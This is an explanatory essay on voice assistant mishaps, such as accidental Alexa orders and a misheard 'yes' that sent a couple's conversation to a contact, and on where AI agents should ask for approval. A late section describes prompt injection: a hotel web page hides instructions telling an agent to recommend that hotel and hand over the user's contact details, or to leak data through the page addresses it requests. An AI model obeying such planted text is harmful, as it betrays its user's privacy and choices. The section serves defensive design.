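# Voice assistant mishaps and when AI agents should ask for approval

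## How voice ordering works, and what confirmation and undo are

A voice assistant is software that carries out spoken commands, often through a smart speaker, which is a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection. The best-known examples are Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant. Amazon began selling the first Alexa speakers, called Echo, in 2014 and soon let owners buy from its shop by voice. Mishaps since about 2017 include television setting off attempted orders, a speaker sending off a private conversation after its software misheard a "yes", and children buying things on their parents' accounts.

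These episodes are worth revisiting because AI agents now do similar work with fewer limits. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes a series of actions for a user, such as browsing, buying, emailing or editing files. Its designers must decide where to put approval requests, the points at which an assistant or agent stops to ask a person whether it may act. Designers of voice ordering faced an early and fairly simple version of this choice.

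### One order, from the wake word to the return

Suppose someone says, "Alexa, reorder toothpaste." "Alexa" is the wake word, the word or phrase that makes a device start treating speech as a command. A small program on the speaker constantly checks the sound in the room for it. According to Amazon's *Alexa Privacy and Data Handling Overview* (2018), the speaker keeps only a short stretch of audio in memory, overwrites it continuously, and sends nothing to Amazon until the program detects the wake word.

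For *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) broke into the software of a first-generation Echo and found that it scores how closely each candidate sound matches the wake word, from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.57 counts as the wake word. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 is a near miss, and the Echo sends no audio out of the house. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the speaker is playing music or handling a call, presumably because the extra noise makes the word harder to pick out. The wake word model took up less than 2 megabytes, so some false activations (a device waking when nobody addressed it) were to be expected.

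After a match, the speaker lights up and streams audio to Amazon's servers, where a more powerful program checks for the wake word again. If it doesn't find the wake word, the stream stops, usually within a second or two. Schönherr and colleagues date this second check to May 2017, so the speakers in that January's mishaps probably had only the first check.

Speech recognition then turns the audio into several candidate sentences, each with a confidence score, and Alexa acts on the highest-scoring one. For a question about the weather in Menlo Park, Amazon lists "watt is the whether in men lo park" as a candidate that might score lower. Another program then identifies the intent, or the kind of thing the speaker wants, and fills in the details it requires. A weather request needs a place and a time, an order needs an item and a quantity, and a message needs a recipient. A mistake at this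 stage can produce a well-formed command that nobody gave.

When a customer asks for "toothpaste", Alexa has to choose a specific product. At first, customers could order only things they had bought before, according to Amazon help text quoted in Steiner's *Amazon Echo Adds Shopping Commands and Product Suggestions*. Amazon later opened voice ordering to almost anything eligible for Prime, its paid membership scheme. McGee's *Amazon finally enables product orders through Echo* reports that, after that change, Alexa searched the customer's past orders first, then "Amazon's Choice" products (a label for highly rated, well-priced goods), then everything else.

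Alexa then asks the user to confirm the order. In an example from the technology site How-To Geek, it says it has found the toothpaste in the order history, gives the total as $5.99 and asks, "Should I order it?" The microphone reopens for the answer, as it does for other follow-up questions, without requiring a second wake word or any comparable safeguard.

When the customer says yes, Amazon charges the account's default payment method and ships to the default address. Each product is a separate order, though a customer can ask for several of the same item, according to a walk-through by Tom's Guide. Amazon then emails a receipt, which is sometimes how the account holder first learns of the order. The parents of a six-year-old in Dallas found out this way that their child had ordered a dollhouse and cookies, according to PhoneArena's *Amazon's Alexa hears anchorman report story, puts in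 orders for dollhouses*. The customer can still cancel by voice straight after ordering, or on the website for about 30 minutes, and can return the goods later.

### Explicit confirmation, implicit confirmation and undo

The toothpaste question is an explicit confirmation, in which the system states what it is about to do and waits for a yes. With an implicit confirmation, the system states what it understood and goes ahead unless the user objects. For example, when someone asks for a ten-minute timer, the speaker answers "ten minutes, starting now", and the timer is already running. An undo comes after the action and reverses it fully or partly. Saying "cancel my order" just after saying yes is an undo. Sending a dollhouse back to the warehouse is also an undo, but it takes longer.

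If the user doesn't answer an explicit confirmation question, the purchase doesn't go through. With implicit confirmation, or with undo as the only protection, the action stands unless the user objects, although with undo they may have days to notice a mistake. Explicit confirmation therefore protects people who are out of the room or not paying attention, but it adds an exchange to every order, including those the assistant got right. Implicit confirmation and undo require almost no extra effort when the assistant is right, but they depend on somebody noticing when it is wrong.

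Undo also depends on reversibility, which is how fully someone can reverse an action's effects and how much effort or money that takes. A user can easily stop a timer but can't take back a message the recipient has already read.

Amazon has mixed these methods from the start. According to a June 2019 copy of Amazon's help page *Place Orders with Alexa*, which survives as a court exhibit, Alexa asked before ordering an ordinary product but put groceries into a cart without asking. For AmazonFresh, one of Amazon's grocery services, Alexa would even choose a product the customer had never bought, based on what other customers most often picked. This was reasonable because the customer still had to check out before buying anything. The cart is a simple form of staging, in which an agent holds its changes in a provisional state until the user accepts them. In the current version of the help page,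 ordinary products also go into the cart, and prompts then lead the customer through the purchase.

### Amazon's settings in January 2017

In January 2017 the Echo came with voice purchasing switched on, and it did not distinguish one person's voice from another's, so a visitor could place an order as easily as the owner. Hackett (2017), in *Amazon Echo’s Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*, blamed that month's mishaps on this combination.

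Every purchase still needed a spoken yes. Owners could also require a four-digit code or turn voice purchasing off, and physical goods came with free returns. Amazon listed these protections in a statement after the Dallas order, which appears in GeekWire's *Amazon gently stresses several ways Alexa could have stopped…* (2017). The company said that anyone who had ordered by accident could say no when asked. This describes the design fairly but assumes that the person who answers is the person who pays. The BBC's *Amazon Echos activated by TV comment* reports that the family had used none of the optional controls, which was presumably true of most families with a new speaker.

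The code was much weaker than a bank PIN. Pullen (2017), in *How to Stop the Amazon Echo From Buying Stuff*, explained that the customer had to say it aloud after asking for the purchase. How-To Geek added that the app displayed it in plain text, and advised readers to choose a number they used nowhere else, since their children were bound to overhear it. The code was better at preventing accidental orders than at stopping determined children. Saying four digits gives a person time to reconsider, and a television programme would have to say the right one of 10,000 possible codes.

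In May 2026, Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* still described purchasing as on by default and the spoken code as optional.

### What changes with an AI agent

A toothpaste order is one action, so a single question can cover all of it. Organising a child's birthday party for under $100 takes many actions. An AI agent might search several shops, assume a number of guests, choose a cake, pay for it all and email the other parents, with no obvious point at which to ask its one question. If the agent asks only at the end, the user is approving decisions made twenty steps earlier, which may no longer be visible. Asking at every step can cause approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many approval requests.

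The agent has more freedom to choose details than Alexa had, though Alexa was already picking brands for people in 2017. But Alexa could read out its whole choice and the price in one sentence, which the agent couldn't do for the party.

Access to the user's accounts seems to me the bigger change in kind. Amazon ran the shop that took Echo orders and set its return policy, so it could usually fix its own software's mistakes. When an agent works through the user's own email, bank and file storage, its actions look to everyone else like the user's, and no single company can reverse them all.

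Rijo (2026), in *Amazon's Alexa for Shopping takes orders by text, invite-only for now*, reported in November that invited US customers were getting a phone contact named Alexa Shopping, which reorders, tracks prices and buys by text message. Ordering by text avoids most mishearing because it doesn't use a microphone, but the software can still understand the words correctly and make a bad choice.

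### How far to trust the record

What outsiders know about voice mishaps comes from press reports, company statements, incident databases and laboratory measurements, and these are of very uneven quality.

Some press accounts of the dollhouse incident went beyond the evidence, which supports only attempted orders. After a San Diego news anchor repeated the words "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse" on air, Pullen wrote that dollhouse sales on Amazon had surged, and iTech Post's *Alexa Went On A Dollhouse Shopping Spree After Hearing “Command”* (2017) said the anchor had cost viewers $160. Hackett reported only that "a handful" of people had said their devices tried to buy one, and that the anchor did not think any purchase had gone through. The fact-checking site Snopes looked for a viewer who had received an unwanted dollhouse and found nobody.

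Snopes also had doubts about the Dallas order itself. Its staff tried the child's reported sentence on two devices and never reached a purchase question, and a video of the family's log seemed to show Alexa replying that it couldn't find an answer. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Amazon runs most of Alexa on its own servers and could have changed its behaviour in the month or so between the order and the Snopes article. The family also had the dollhouse and was already eating the cookies, according to GeekWire. More likely, the conversation went on longer than the published log shows, and somebody confirmed the purchase.

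Company statements are more trustworthy about how a product works than about how often it fails. Outsiders have checked some of what Amazon says about how its products work. Snopes could not get Alexa to order anything without a spoken confirmation, and Schönherr and colleagues decrypted an Echo's traffic and confirmed that it sent microphone audio only while its light was on. But Amazon's statement about the dollhouses contained no numbers. GeekWire and Snopes printed nearly the same version of it, so their articles count as one source.

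The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm from AI systems, lists 35 press reports under a single entry on Alexa responding to sounds around it. They include GeekWire's careful article and the iTech Post article that gives the $160 figure. The archive is useful for finding reports, but the count of 35 measures how widely the story was covered, not how often such incidents happen.

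The strongest evidence comes from laboratory work. Schönherr and colleagues played television shows, news and speech recordings to 11 smart speakers from 8 manufacturers, and published more than 1,000 verified sounds that wrongly woke a speaker so that others could repeat the test. But they studied false activations, and several more steps must follow before a speaker places an order. Nobody outside Amazon seems to know what share of voice orders were unintended.

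### How many people bought by voice

Without that share, we can at least estimate how many people ordered by voice at all. Quartz's *Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice* (2018) reported leaked figures from the news site The Information. Amazon had sold about 50 million Alexa speakers, customers had used only 2% of them to buy something from Amazon in the first seven months of 2018, and 90% of the people who tried it did not try again. HotHardware's *Amazon Echo Data Leak Highlights Significant Hurdles To Voice Shopping Adoption* calculated that roughly a million people had bought something by voice and about 100,000 of them had done so again. This counts each speaker as one owner, which overstates the number of owners because some homes have several speakers. Amazon disputed the figures but did not provide others.

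Surveys have reported far more voice shopping than Amazon's leaked data showed. MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent* compares the leak with a 2017 survey in which 19% of consumers had bought something through a virtual assistant in the past year, and a 2018 survey in which more than 70% of smart speaker owners had done so in the past three months. MarTech found these results very hard to reconcile with the leak. Some respondents may have counted adding batteries to a shopping list as a purchase, which could explain part of the gap. MarTech also cited Amazon's claim that Prime members bought one Alexa-only deal per second on Prime Day in 2016, which comes to only about 86,000 purchases over 24 hours.

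The leak is second-hand and anonymous, but it describes recorded orders, so it is probably more accurate about purchases from Amazon. If so, the mishaps came from around a million buyers, most of whom ordered once. If only one buyer in a thousand had made a mistaken order, there would still have been about a thousand mistakes, nearly all of them not interesting enough for a newspaper to report.

AI shopping already has a far larger pool of potential buyers than voice shopping. Amazon counted more than 400 million users of Alexa for Shopping, its AI shopping assistant, in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Active users nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2026 (Wassel, 2026, *Amazon customers are embracing Alexa for Shopping*). Many of them probably only asked about a product. But if one in a hundred of the 400 million let the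 assistant place an order, that would be four million buyers, about four times the leaked figure for voice.

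## Devices that act on words not meant for them

An unwanted order often starts when a device treats overheard words as a command. Sometimes the device mistakes a similar phrase for the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa". At other times somebody did say "Alexa", but on television or to another person in the room. A more accurate detector would reduce the first kind of mistake, but the device would still wake when a news anchor said the name on air. The best-known cases of 2017 all involved the real wake word.

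### Why detectors accept near matches

Every detector has a threshold, such as the Echo's 0.57. With a higher threshold, the speaker misses more requests, and with a lower one, it wakes for more sounds that only resemble its wake word. Manufacturers tend to prefer extra wake-ups to missed requests. Dorothea Kolossa, one of the researchers who tested the 11 speakers, said in Ruhr University Bochum's *When speech assistants listen even though they shouldn’t* that the devices are deliberately "somewhat forgiving" because they have to understand their owners.

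Evidence from homes is mixed on the usual explanation, that a missed wake word annoys people more than a false activation. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) followed 15 Alexa speakers for a month, using separate recorders to capture what Amazon's logs leave out. In 2,552 exchanges, Alexa missed 69 requests and woke unprompted 15 times, so even a forgiving detector missed requests more than four times as often as it activated by mistake. But participants reacted to 40% of the false activations and only 4% of the missed requests, though they may have repeated those requests without comment. Most of the speakers were in the homes of people living alone, where there was less conversation to overhear.

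Better models have not removed the trade-off. In *Not All Speech Is Intent*, Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026) tested an extra check at Samsung, in which a language model uses the audio and transcript to judge whether the user meant to wake the device. They ran it on 1,309 false activations and 2,258 real requests made in difficult conditions, such as background noise or cut-off audio. The check blocks a request only when its confidence that the activation was false reaches a set level.

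| Confidence needed to block | False activations blocked | Real requests blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55% | 21% |
| 0.90 | 25% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 0.2% |

Blocking about half of the false activations therefore meant refusing one real request in five. Saraswat and colleagues then added a layer that learns from what users do next, such as saying "stop" or repeating a command. At the middle setting, this improved both figures, with 41% of false activations blocked and 6.5% of real requests refused. The test included some of the cases the layer had learned from, so the gain on new cases is probably smaller.

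### How often speakers wake for nothing

Schönherr and colleagues put their 11 speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber, with a light sensor on each speaker to log when its indicator came on. They played 24 hours of audio from each of 13 sources: five television shows, four news programmes and four collections of recorded speech. They repeated all of it once, then replayed each suspect passage ten times. Two reviewers excluded cases where somebody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander".

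Over those 312 hours of English audio, "Alexa" had about 100 confirmed false activations, or one every three hours. Microsoft's Cortana had nearly 200 and Apple's "Hey Siri" fewer than 10. Six hours of noise without speech or music caused no activations, though a car horn in *The Simpsons* set off "Alexa". The second check on the manufacturer's servers missed about half of the false activations for many wake words, but Microsoft's let through only 8 of 197.

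The published collection of sounds may be smaller than the 1,000 reported in 2020. The journal version of the study, *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2022), reports more than 350.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), a second team, led by Dubois and Kolcun, tested seven speakers using only television. They played 134 hours of 12 Netflix shows, more than a million words, twice in Boston and twice in London. They filmed the speakers' lights to detect activations, and searched the subtitles to exclude those where a wake word was actually spoken. In Boston they also replayed the passages that had activated a speaker, ten more times for most devices.

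The most quoted result from Dubois and colleagues, 0.95 false activations an hour, comes from one device, the Google Home Mini, during one show, *The West Wing*. Across all the shows, the highest rate for any device was 0.40 an hour. In February 2020 The Independent reported up to 19 recordings a day, based on preliminary findings that the researchers have since replaced. Most of the false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the repeats, so an owner who tries to reproduce one will usually fail, which makes complaints hard to check.

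The two studies rank the speakers differently. Apple's HomePod woke wrongly 0.38 times an hour in the Netflix test, one of the highest rates. In the soundproof chamber, its rate was less than a tenth of that, the lowest of the English-language speakers. One likely reason is that Schönherr's team counted a sound only if it woke the speaker again during the ten replays, which would exclude many one-off events. Apple may also have updated the software between the tests. Brand rankings from either study therefore deserve little weight, but both studies suggest that the worst devices wake wrongly about once every two hours of continuous dialogue.

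The number of false activations in a home depends on how much talk the speaker hears. At the chamber's rate for "Alexa", three hours of television an evening would produce about one a day, and Amazon's servers would dismiss perhaps half of them. Few of the rest would sound like an order, so accidental purchase attempts should be much rarer than false activations.

Recording is the more frequent harm. In the Netflix test, a tenth of the HomePod's false activations lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to catch a sentence or two of private conversation. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a US class action over such recordings, in a deal made public in January 2025, and Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case a year later. Both companies denied wrongdoing. Asking "Should I order it?" does not prevent this harm, because the device has already sent the audio out of the house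 by the time it asks.

### The dollhouse, the Whopper and the cat food

In January 2017, Jim Patton, an anchor at the San Diego station CW6, said on air, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse'." According to The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'*, the station said many viewers complained that their own Echos had then tried to order one.

The headline turns Patton's remark into a command, and the speakers probably made the same mistake. "Alexa ordered me" and "Alexa, order me" sound nearly identical. When Snopes tested its own devices, "order" was the only word that seemed to start a purchase. Patton had said "Alexa", so a second check for the wake word would have confirmed it.

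The remaining protection was the spoken "yes" needed to confirm an order. It probably stopped most of these purchases, but the only evidence is that nobody reported receiving an unwanted dollhouse. Nobody counted how many speakers asked for confirmation, and some may have failed earlier, for instance because they couldn't find a product.

Three months later, Burger King set off speakers on purpose. An actor in its television advertisement said, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and Google Home speakers within earshot read out the Wikipedia entry. VentureBeat later recalled speakers around the country looking up the sandwich's ingredients. People edited the entry to add unpleasant ingredients, and within hours Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advertisement's recording.

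Google Home answered the advertiser's question without first asking for a spoken "yes". That design was reasonable, because asking permission before every factual answer would make a speaker too annoying to use. But it let outsiders control what the speaker said, because the advertiser supplied the question and whoever had last edited Wikipedia supplied the answer.

The third case involved an advertisement for Amazon's Echo Dot that aired on British television in October 2017. In it, a man says, "Alexa, re-order Purina cat food", and Alexa replies that it has found some and asks whether he would like to buy it. A viewer complained that their Echo Dot had ordered cat food. The UK's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), ruled on the complaint in 2018.

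Amazon had marked the advertisement so that its devices would ignore it, but this viewer's device responded. Amazon's records showed an order for cat food that day, which the customer had cancelled immediately. The company said it would otherwise have cancelled the order automatically and refunded it, because nobody had confirmed it. The regulator accepted this and did not uphold the complaint.

The ASA's conclusion that a purchase could not happen without the account owner's knowledge went further than the evidence, though. A required "yes" shows only that the software registered a yes, which could come from a guest, a child or the television, or could be a mishearing. Amazon's mention of a refund is also hard to reconcile with a system that takes no money before confirmation. It is unclear from the ruling whether the refund was there in case the system failed, or whether an order could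 exist in some form before anyone said yes. The customer in this case noticed and acted, so the automatic cancellation was not tested.

### Recognising a broadcast by its sound

A broadcast can contain the real wake word, so Amazon tries to recognise the broadcast itself. VentureBeat described the method in 2019. The software divides a recording into a grid of frequency bands and short time windows, and measures the energy in each cell. It then compares neighbouring cells and stores one bit for each small block, depending on whether the energy rises or falls. These bits form an acoustic fingerprint. Two recordings match if few enough of their bits differ, so the method can tolerate poor television sound and kitchen noise.

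Amazon can prepare an advertisement's fingerprint in advance. In *Audio Fingerprinting*, its guide for advertisers, Amazon asks for the final audio at least 12 business days before a television campaign starts, with distinct sound rather than silence in the three seconds before and after "Alexa". Amazon recommends leaving the wake word out of advertisements that will play on Alexa speakers, because it has no reliable way to stop a speaker from waking itself.

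An Echo can store only a few of these fingerprints. Schönherr and colleagues found 50 on theirs, with about 40 new ones arriving each week, mostly for current advertisements. If the sound matches a stored fingerprint, the speaker doesn't wake. Otherwise it wakes and sends the audio to Amazon, which has a much larger collection. The team also saw the Echo report matches with commercials that weren't in its database, so the method can produce false matches and might ignore a real customer.

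Nobody can submit a live remark like Patton's in advance, so Amazon's servers compare requests that arrive at about the same time from different homes. If the audio matches that of at least two other customers, the software treats it as a possible broadcast and can instruct the devices to ignore it. Amazon said this stops as many as 80 to 90 percent of devices from responding, and conceded in a post quoted by Quartz that it "isn't perfect". If a programme woke a million Echos, at least 100,000 would still respond. Because the method needs matching audio from several homes, it offers no protection against a sound that reaches only one.

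Owners can mute the microphones with a button, but few seem to. In interviews that Schönherr and colleagues cite, most people preferred to unplug the speaker. Some didn't trust the button, and muting removes the hands-free control they bought the speaker for. The team proposed a spoken alternative. Saying "Alexa, please start ignoring me" would stop the speaker from using its cloud services until somebody said "Alexa, Alexa, Alexa". A television is unlikely to play that second phrase by accident, although an advertiser could include it deliberately.

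### A web page in the place of the television

AI agents usually have no wake word, but they also have to decide which words are commands. An agent's language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and whatever the agent reads while working as one stream of text. Labels may mark where each part came from, but the model has to learn to respect them, and it sometimes fails. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction from its user.

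Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels, and one hotel's page includes an instruction for AI agents to recommend that hotel and pass on the user's contact details. A person would probably ignore the instruction or find it suspicious, but an agent may follow it, much as an Echo acted on a remark meant for breakfast television viewers.

It is often impossible to tell from wording alone whom a sentence is for. Kim, Anjum and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Attention System (SAS)*, give the example of "turn that on", which a person might say to a speaker or to someone on the sofa. Their detector, built at the company Attention Labs, uses sound, video and recent conversation history. When they removed the history, the detector's F1 score, a combined measure of missed requests and false alarms, fell from 0.95 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. They chose test recordings with many ambiguous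 remarks, so history probably matters less in ordinary use. For an agent, the equivalent context is where the text came from and what the user originally asked for. For example, a request to compare hotels doesn't give the agent a reason to send anybody contact details.

The problem is in some ways worse for agents than for smart speakers. Patton wasn't trying to order anything, but someone who writes a malicious page can test different wordings until one works. Users can hardly block outside text the way they mute a speaker, since reading it is much of what the agent is for. Matching requests across customers could help against a page that thousands of agents visit, but it would miss an email written for one person, just as Amazon's servers would miss a sound played in one home.

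An approval request helps when the user never wanted the injected action. If the agent asks permission to email a stranger in the middle of a hotel search, the user has good reason to refuse, just as the San Diego viewers had good reason to refuse the dollhouse orders. An approval button can also be more secure than a spoken "yes", which an open microphone can pick up from a television. A web page can't press the button, provided the agent can't operate it either.

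Approval protects the user much less when injected text changes how the agent carries out a task the user wanted. In the hotel example, the user expects a booking request, so "Book the Grand for $180?" looks normal even if the agent chose the Grand only because of a hidden line on the hotel's page. The user could catch this only by seeing the alternatives and where the recommendation came from. The agent may also describe the action wrongly, since the model that misread the page usually writes the approval question too. Software outside the model can take the payee, amount and recipient directly from the pending transaction, which makes those details harder to falsify, but this doesn't show the user whether the choice was a good one.

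Some harmful actions never trigger an approval request. Designers usually let an agent search and open pages freely, for the same reason that Google Home answered questions about hamburgers without asking. But the address an agent requests can contain words from the user's files or messages, so an injected instruction could make the agent leak private data just by opening a page. Asking before every page would interrupt the user too often, so designers need other limits, such as keeping private data away from an agent while it reads pages that strangers wrote.

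## When the assistant mishears a yes

In May 2018, a woman in Portland, Oregon, told the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that an Echo had recorded her and her husband talking at home and sent the recording to one of his employees. The requirement for a spoken "yes", which probably stopped the dollhouse orders, did not stop this message. According to Amazon, Alexa asked for confirmation, and its software mistook part of the couple's conversation for a "yes".

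### The Portland message

The employee phoned from Seattle and told the couple to unplug their Alexa devices. They doubted him until he described the conversation he had received, which was about hardwood floors. According to *A Woman Claims Her Amazon Alexa Device Recorded a Conversation* (Pullen, 2018), an Amazon engineer later told the woman, who gave only the name Danielle, that the company's logs matched her account.

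Amazon first said only that this was "an extremely rare occurrence". Its fuller statement, which appears in WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*, lists what the software registered at each step, all of it from background conversation.

| What the software registered | What Alexa did next |
|---|---|
| "Alexa" | Woke and began sending audio to Amazon |
| A request to send a message | Asked "To whom?" |
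| A name in the couple's contact list | Repeated the name and asked "right?" |
| "Right" | Sent the recording |

The statement doesn't explain when the speaker recorded the message, which may be why WHYY counts at least five mishearings and not four. It also doesn't explain how two people failed to notice a speaker asking them questions. KIRO's reporter, Gary Horcher, called this the most disturbing part in a radio interview reported by the news site MyNorthwest. One guess is that the device that was activated was in the next room or turned down low, since the couple had one in every room. Nobody outside Amazon has published the logs, but the recipient had the audio file, so there is little doubt that the Echo sent it.

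A man in North Carolina had reported the year before that his Echo sent 20 seconds of conversation to his insurance agent. Amazon called such incidents "extremely rare" but never said how often they happened. DW's *Amazon's Alexa shares private conversation* (2018) cites a forecast that more than 40 million Americans would use an Amazon speaker at least once a month that year. If each of them had ten conversations a day near the speaker, a fault that affected one conversation in a billion would still send out a recording every two or three days.

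### Why four checks failed together

Four checks in a row look very safe if they fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. If each check wrongly passes background talk 5% of the time, all four fail in 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of conversations, or about 6 in a million.

The Portland checks were not independent, because they all relied on the same microphone, speech recogniser and conversation between two people who weren't talking to Alexa. Whatever caused the first failure, such as muffled speech from the next room, was probably still there for the other three. Each later check's failure rate should therefore be measured in cases where the earlier checks have already failed. If that rate is 30% for each of the last three, all four fail in 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 of conversations, or about 1,350 in a million. That is more than 200 times as many as if the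 checks were independent and each failed 5% of the time.

These figures are illustrative. The 5% is plausible for the wake word during ten minutes of talk, given the false activation rates measured in the laboratory. But 30% is surely much too high for a phrase as specific as "send message". If it were right, Echos would have sent hundreds of thousands of stray recordings a day. Even with more realistic numbers, adding checks that share a cause of failure helps far less than multiplying their failure rates suggests.

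The later checks were probably weaker still because Alexa's software expects a name after it asks "To whom?" Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, explains that designers often limit what a recogniser can return at each point, because this reduces errors when the user is answering the question. When nobody is answering, the same limit can make the recogniser mistake stray talk for a valid answer. Amazon hasn't said whether Alexa's recogniser worked this way, but it matched background conversation to a name in the contact list, which suggests something similar.

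The final check accepted "right", one of the most common words in conversation. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how listeners say things like "uh huh" and "yeah" to show that they are following. People use "right" the same way, and a couple discussing floors might say it several times in a few minutes. So the recogniser may have identified the word correctly, and the mistake was to treat it as an answer to Alexa, which a more accurate recogniser would not have prevented.

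Alexa also didn't need to hear its wake word again before each answer, and US senators asked about this kind of listening after the incident. *Senators Demand Answers From Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos About Alexa Mishap* (Fleishman, 2018) reported that Jeff Flake and Chris Coons wrote to Amazon's chief executive in June 2018. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2019) asked about a setting that lets Alexa take a series of requests after one wake word, including whether the setting was on by default and how long the device kept listening.

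Requiring a more specific answer would have made an accidental confirmation less likely. People also confirm more explicitly when exact wording matters. In calls to British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Alexa could have required the user to say "send it to" followed by the contact's name. The answer would still come through the same microphone, but two people talking about floors would be very unlikely to say that phrase by chance.

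### What researchers already knew about confirmation

Misheard answers were a familiar problem by 2018. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) asked 46 people to book conference rooms through RoomLine, a telephone system at Carnegie Mellon University. RoomLine extracted no meaning from 17.0% of the callers' 8,278 turns, but it could detect this and ask again. It extracted a wrong meaning from another 13.5% and had no direct sign of the error. The rate of wrong meanings was 9.8% for native English speakers and 22.5% for non-native speakers, so a safeguard that relies on speech recognition protects some users much less than others.

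RoomLine gave each thing it recognised a confidence score from 0 to 1, and used three thresholds to decide what to do.

| Confidence | What RoomLine did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Accepted the information | No question |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Implicit confirmation | "Starting at 2 p.m. ... until what time?" |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Explicit confirmation | "Did you say 10 a.m.?" |
| Below 0.3 | Rejected the information | "Can you please repeat that?" |

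RoomLine asked the slower explicit question only when information had a good chance of being wrong, and combined implicit confirmations with its next question. These thresholds reflect how doubtful the information is but not how much harm a mistake would do. That is tolerable for booking a room, but before sending a private recording, a designer would want an explicit question even at a confidence of 0.9, and Alexa did ask one in Portland.

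Bohus measured how often callers corrected RoomLine when it tried to confirm something wrong. With explicit confirmation, they corrected 250 of 279 errors, a catch rate (the share of wrong actions shown to a person that the person rejects) of about 90%. With implicit confirmation, they immediately corrected only 111 of 229, or 48%.

Callers were not always being careless when they let an error pass. They later corrected 49 of these 118 errors, including 47 that would have spoiled the booking. Most of the errors they never corrected didn't matter to them, such as a whiteboard they hadn't asked for, but 14 were important. Ignoring a mistake is reasonable when the caller knows what it will affect. This is easier to know with a room booking than with an agent that may use the same detail in several later steps.

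RoomLine's handling of the answers is more relevant to Portland. When it asked callers an explicit question to check information, that information was wrong 30.8% of the time before they answered and 16.5% of the time after the recogniser processed their answers. Bohus calculated that with human transcripts of the same answers, the error rate would have fallen to 4.1%. So the software's handling of the replies caused about three-quarters of the remaining errors. The callers had mostly answered correctly, but the recogniser sometimes confused "yes" or "no" with similar-sounding words such as "this" or "small".

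These callers were also speaking into a telephone, to a system they knew was listening. Interpreting a "yes" is harder for a smart speaker across the room, which must first detect whether the word was meant for it.

Bohus's solution was to treat the answer as evidence rather than fact. His statistical model combined the recognised words with other clues, including the confidence score, whether the reply fitted the question, and how often the recogniser got that word wrong. In one example, the system starts with a 23% probability that the caller is leaving from Boston and asks for confirmation. The reply is garbled but includes "no", so the probability of Boston drops to 10%, while Aspen rises to 42%. The system then says "from Aspen" and asks for the destination. The caller answers without objecting, which raises Aspen to 68%.

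With a version of this model that could run during a call, the error rate after explicit confirmation was 4.4%, almost as low as with a perfect transcript. In Portland, a similar method could have carried any doubt about the wake word into the later steps, so that a single "right" would not have been enough. But it would have needed to learn from examples of other people talking to each other, and RoomLine's callers provided few of these.

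### When people try to correct the mistake

Both kinds of confirmation rely on the system understanding an objection, which it may not do. A caller to another Carnegie Mellon system, which planned air travel, asked to go to Huntsville. The city was missing from the system's vocabulary, and the recogniser returned "Seoul". The system said "traveling to Seoul" and asked for a date. The caller objected and named Birmingham instead, but the recogniser garbled this too, and the system took it as a request to travel in the afternoon. It went on to offer a Korean Airlines flight from Chicago to Seoul.

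This was an extreme case of a common problem. According to research that Bohus cites, recognisers get corrections wrong two to three times as often as other speech, because frustrated people speak differently, for instance by exaggerating each sound. Two-thirds of sessions with the travel system included at least one understanding error, and 40% of those sessions broke down completely.

Families with smart speakers often give up too. For *Alexa, You're Really Stupid*, Mavrina, Szczuka and colleagues (2022) gave Echo Dots to German families who had never owned a voice assistant, and analysed five weeks of logs from nine of them. For every 100 requests, the families abandoned an average of 10.8 attempts after Alexa failed to understand, and fixed only about 2. One man wanted a list of the World Health Organization's member states. Alexa told him about Browser Helper Objects, a kind of add-on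 for Internet Explorer. He made nine requests, varying the wording and getting the organisation's name wrong in three of them, and then stopped.

Alexa's replies often gave people little help in understanding what had gone wrong. In the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Alexa, Let’s Work on Your Communication Skills*, the speech-language pathologist Erin Beneteau describes a study of ten American families. She points out that a reply such as "I'm not sure" doesn't show what the problem was, whereas a wrong answer at least shows how Alexa's software interpreted the request. Beneteau suggests that when Alexa is less than 60% certain, it should repeat what it understood and ask whether that is correct.

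A wrong answer about browser add-ons lets the user discover a misunderstanding without harm, but by the time a message has gone to the wrong person, it is too late to prevent the mistake. Before taking an action with consequences, the system needs to show the user how it interpreted the request, as Beneteau's proposal would have it do.

Skantze's *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* describes a different method, used by people who played the part of a dialogue system while a faulty speech recogniser supplied the users' words. When the words made little sense, they tended to ask a question about the task to test their guess about the situation, rather than say they hadn't understood. This works well when a wrong guess would produce an odd answer. It would have been risky in Portland, because almost any background talk would count as a reply to a question like "What's the message?"

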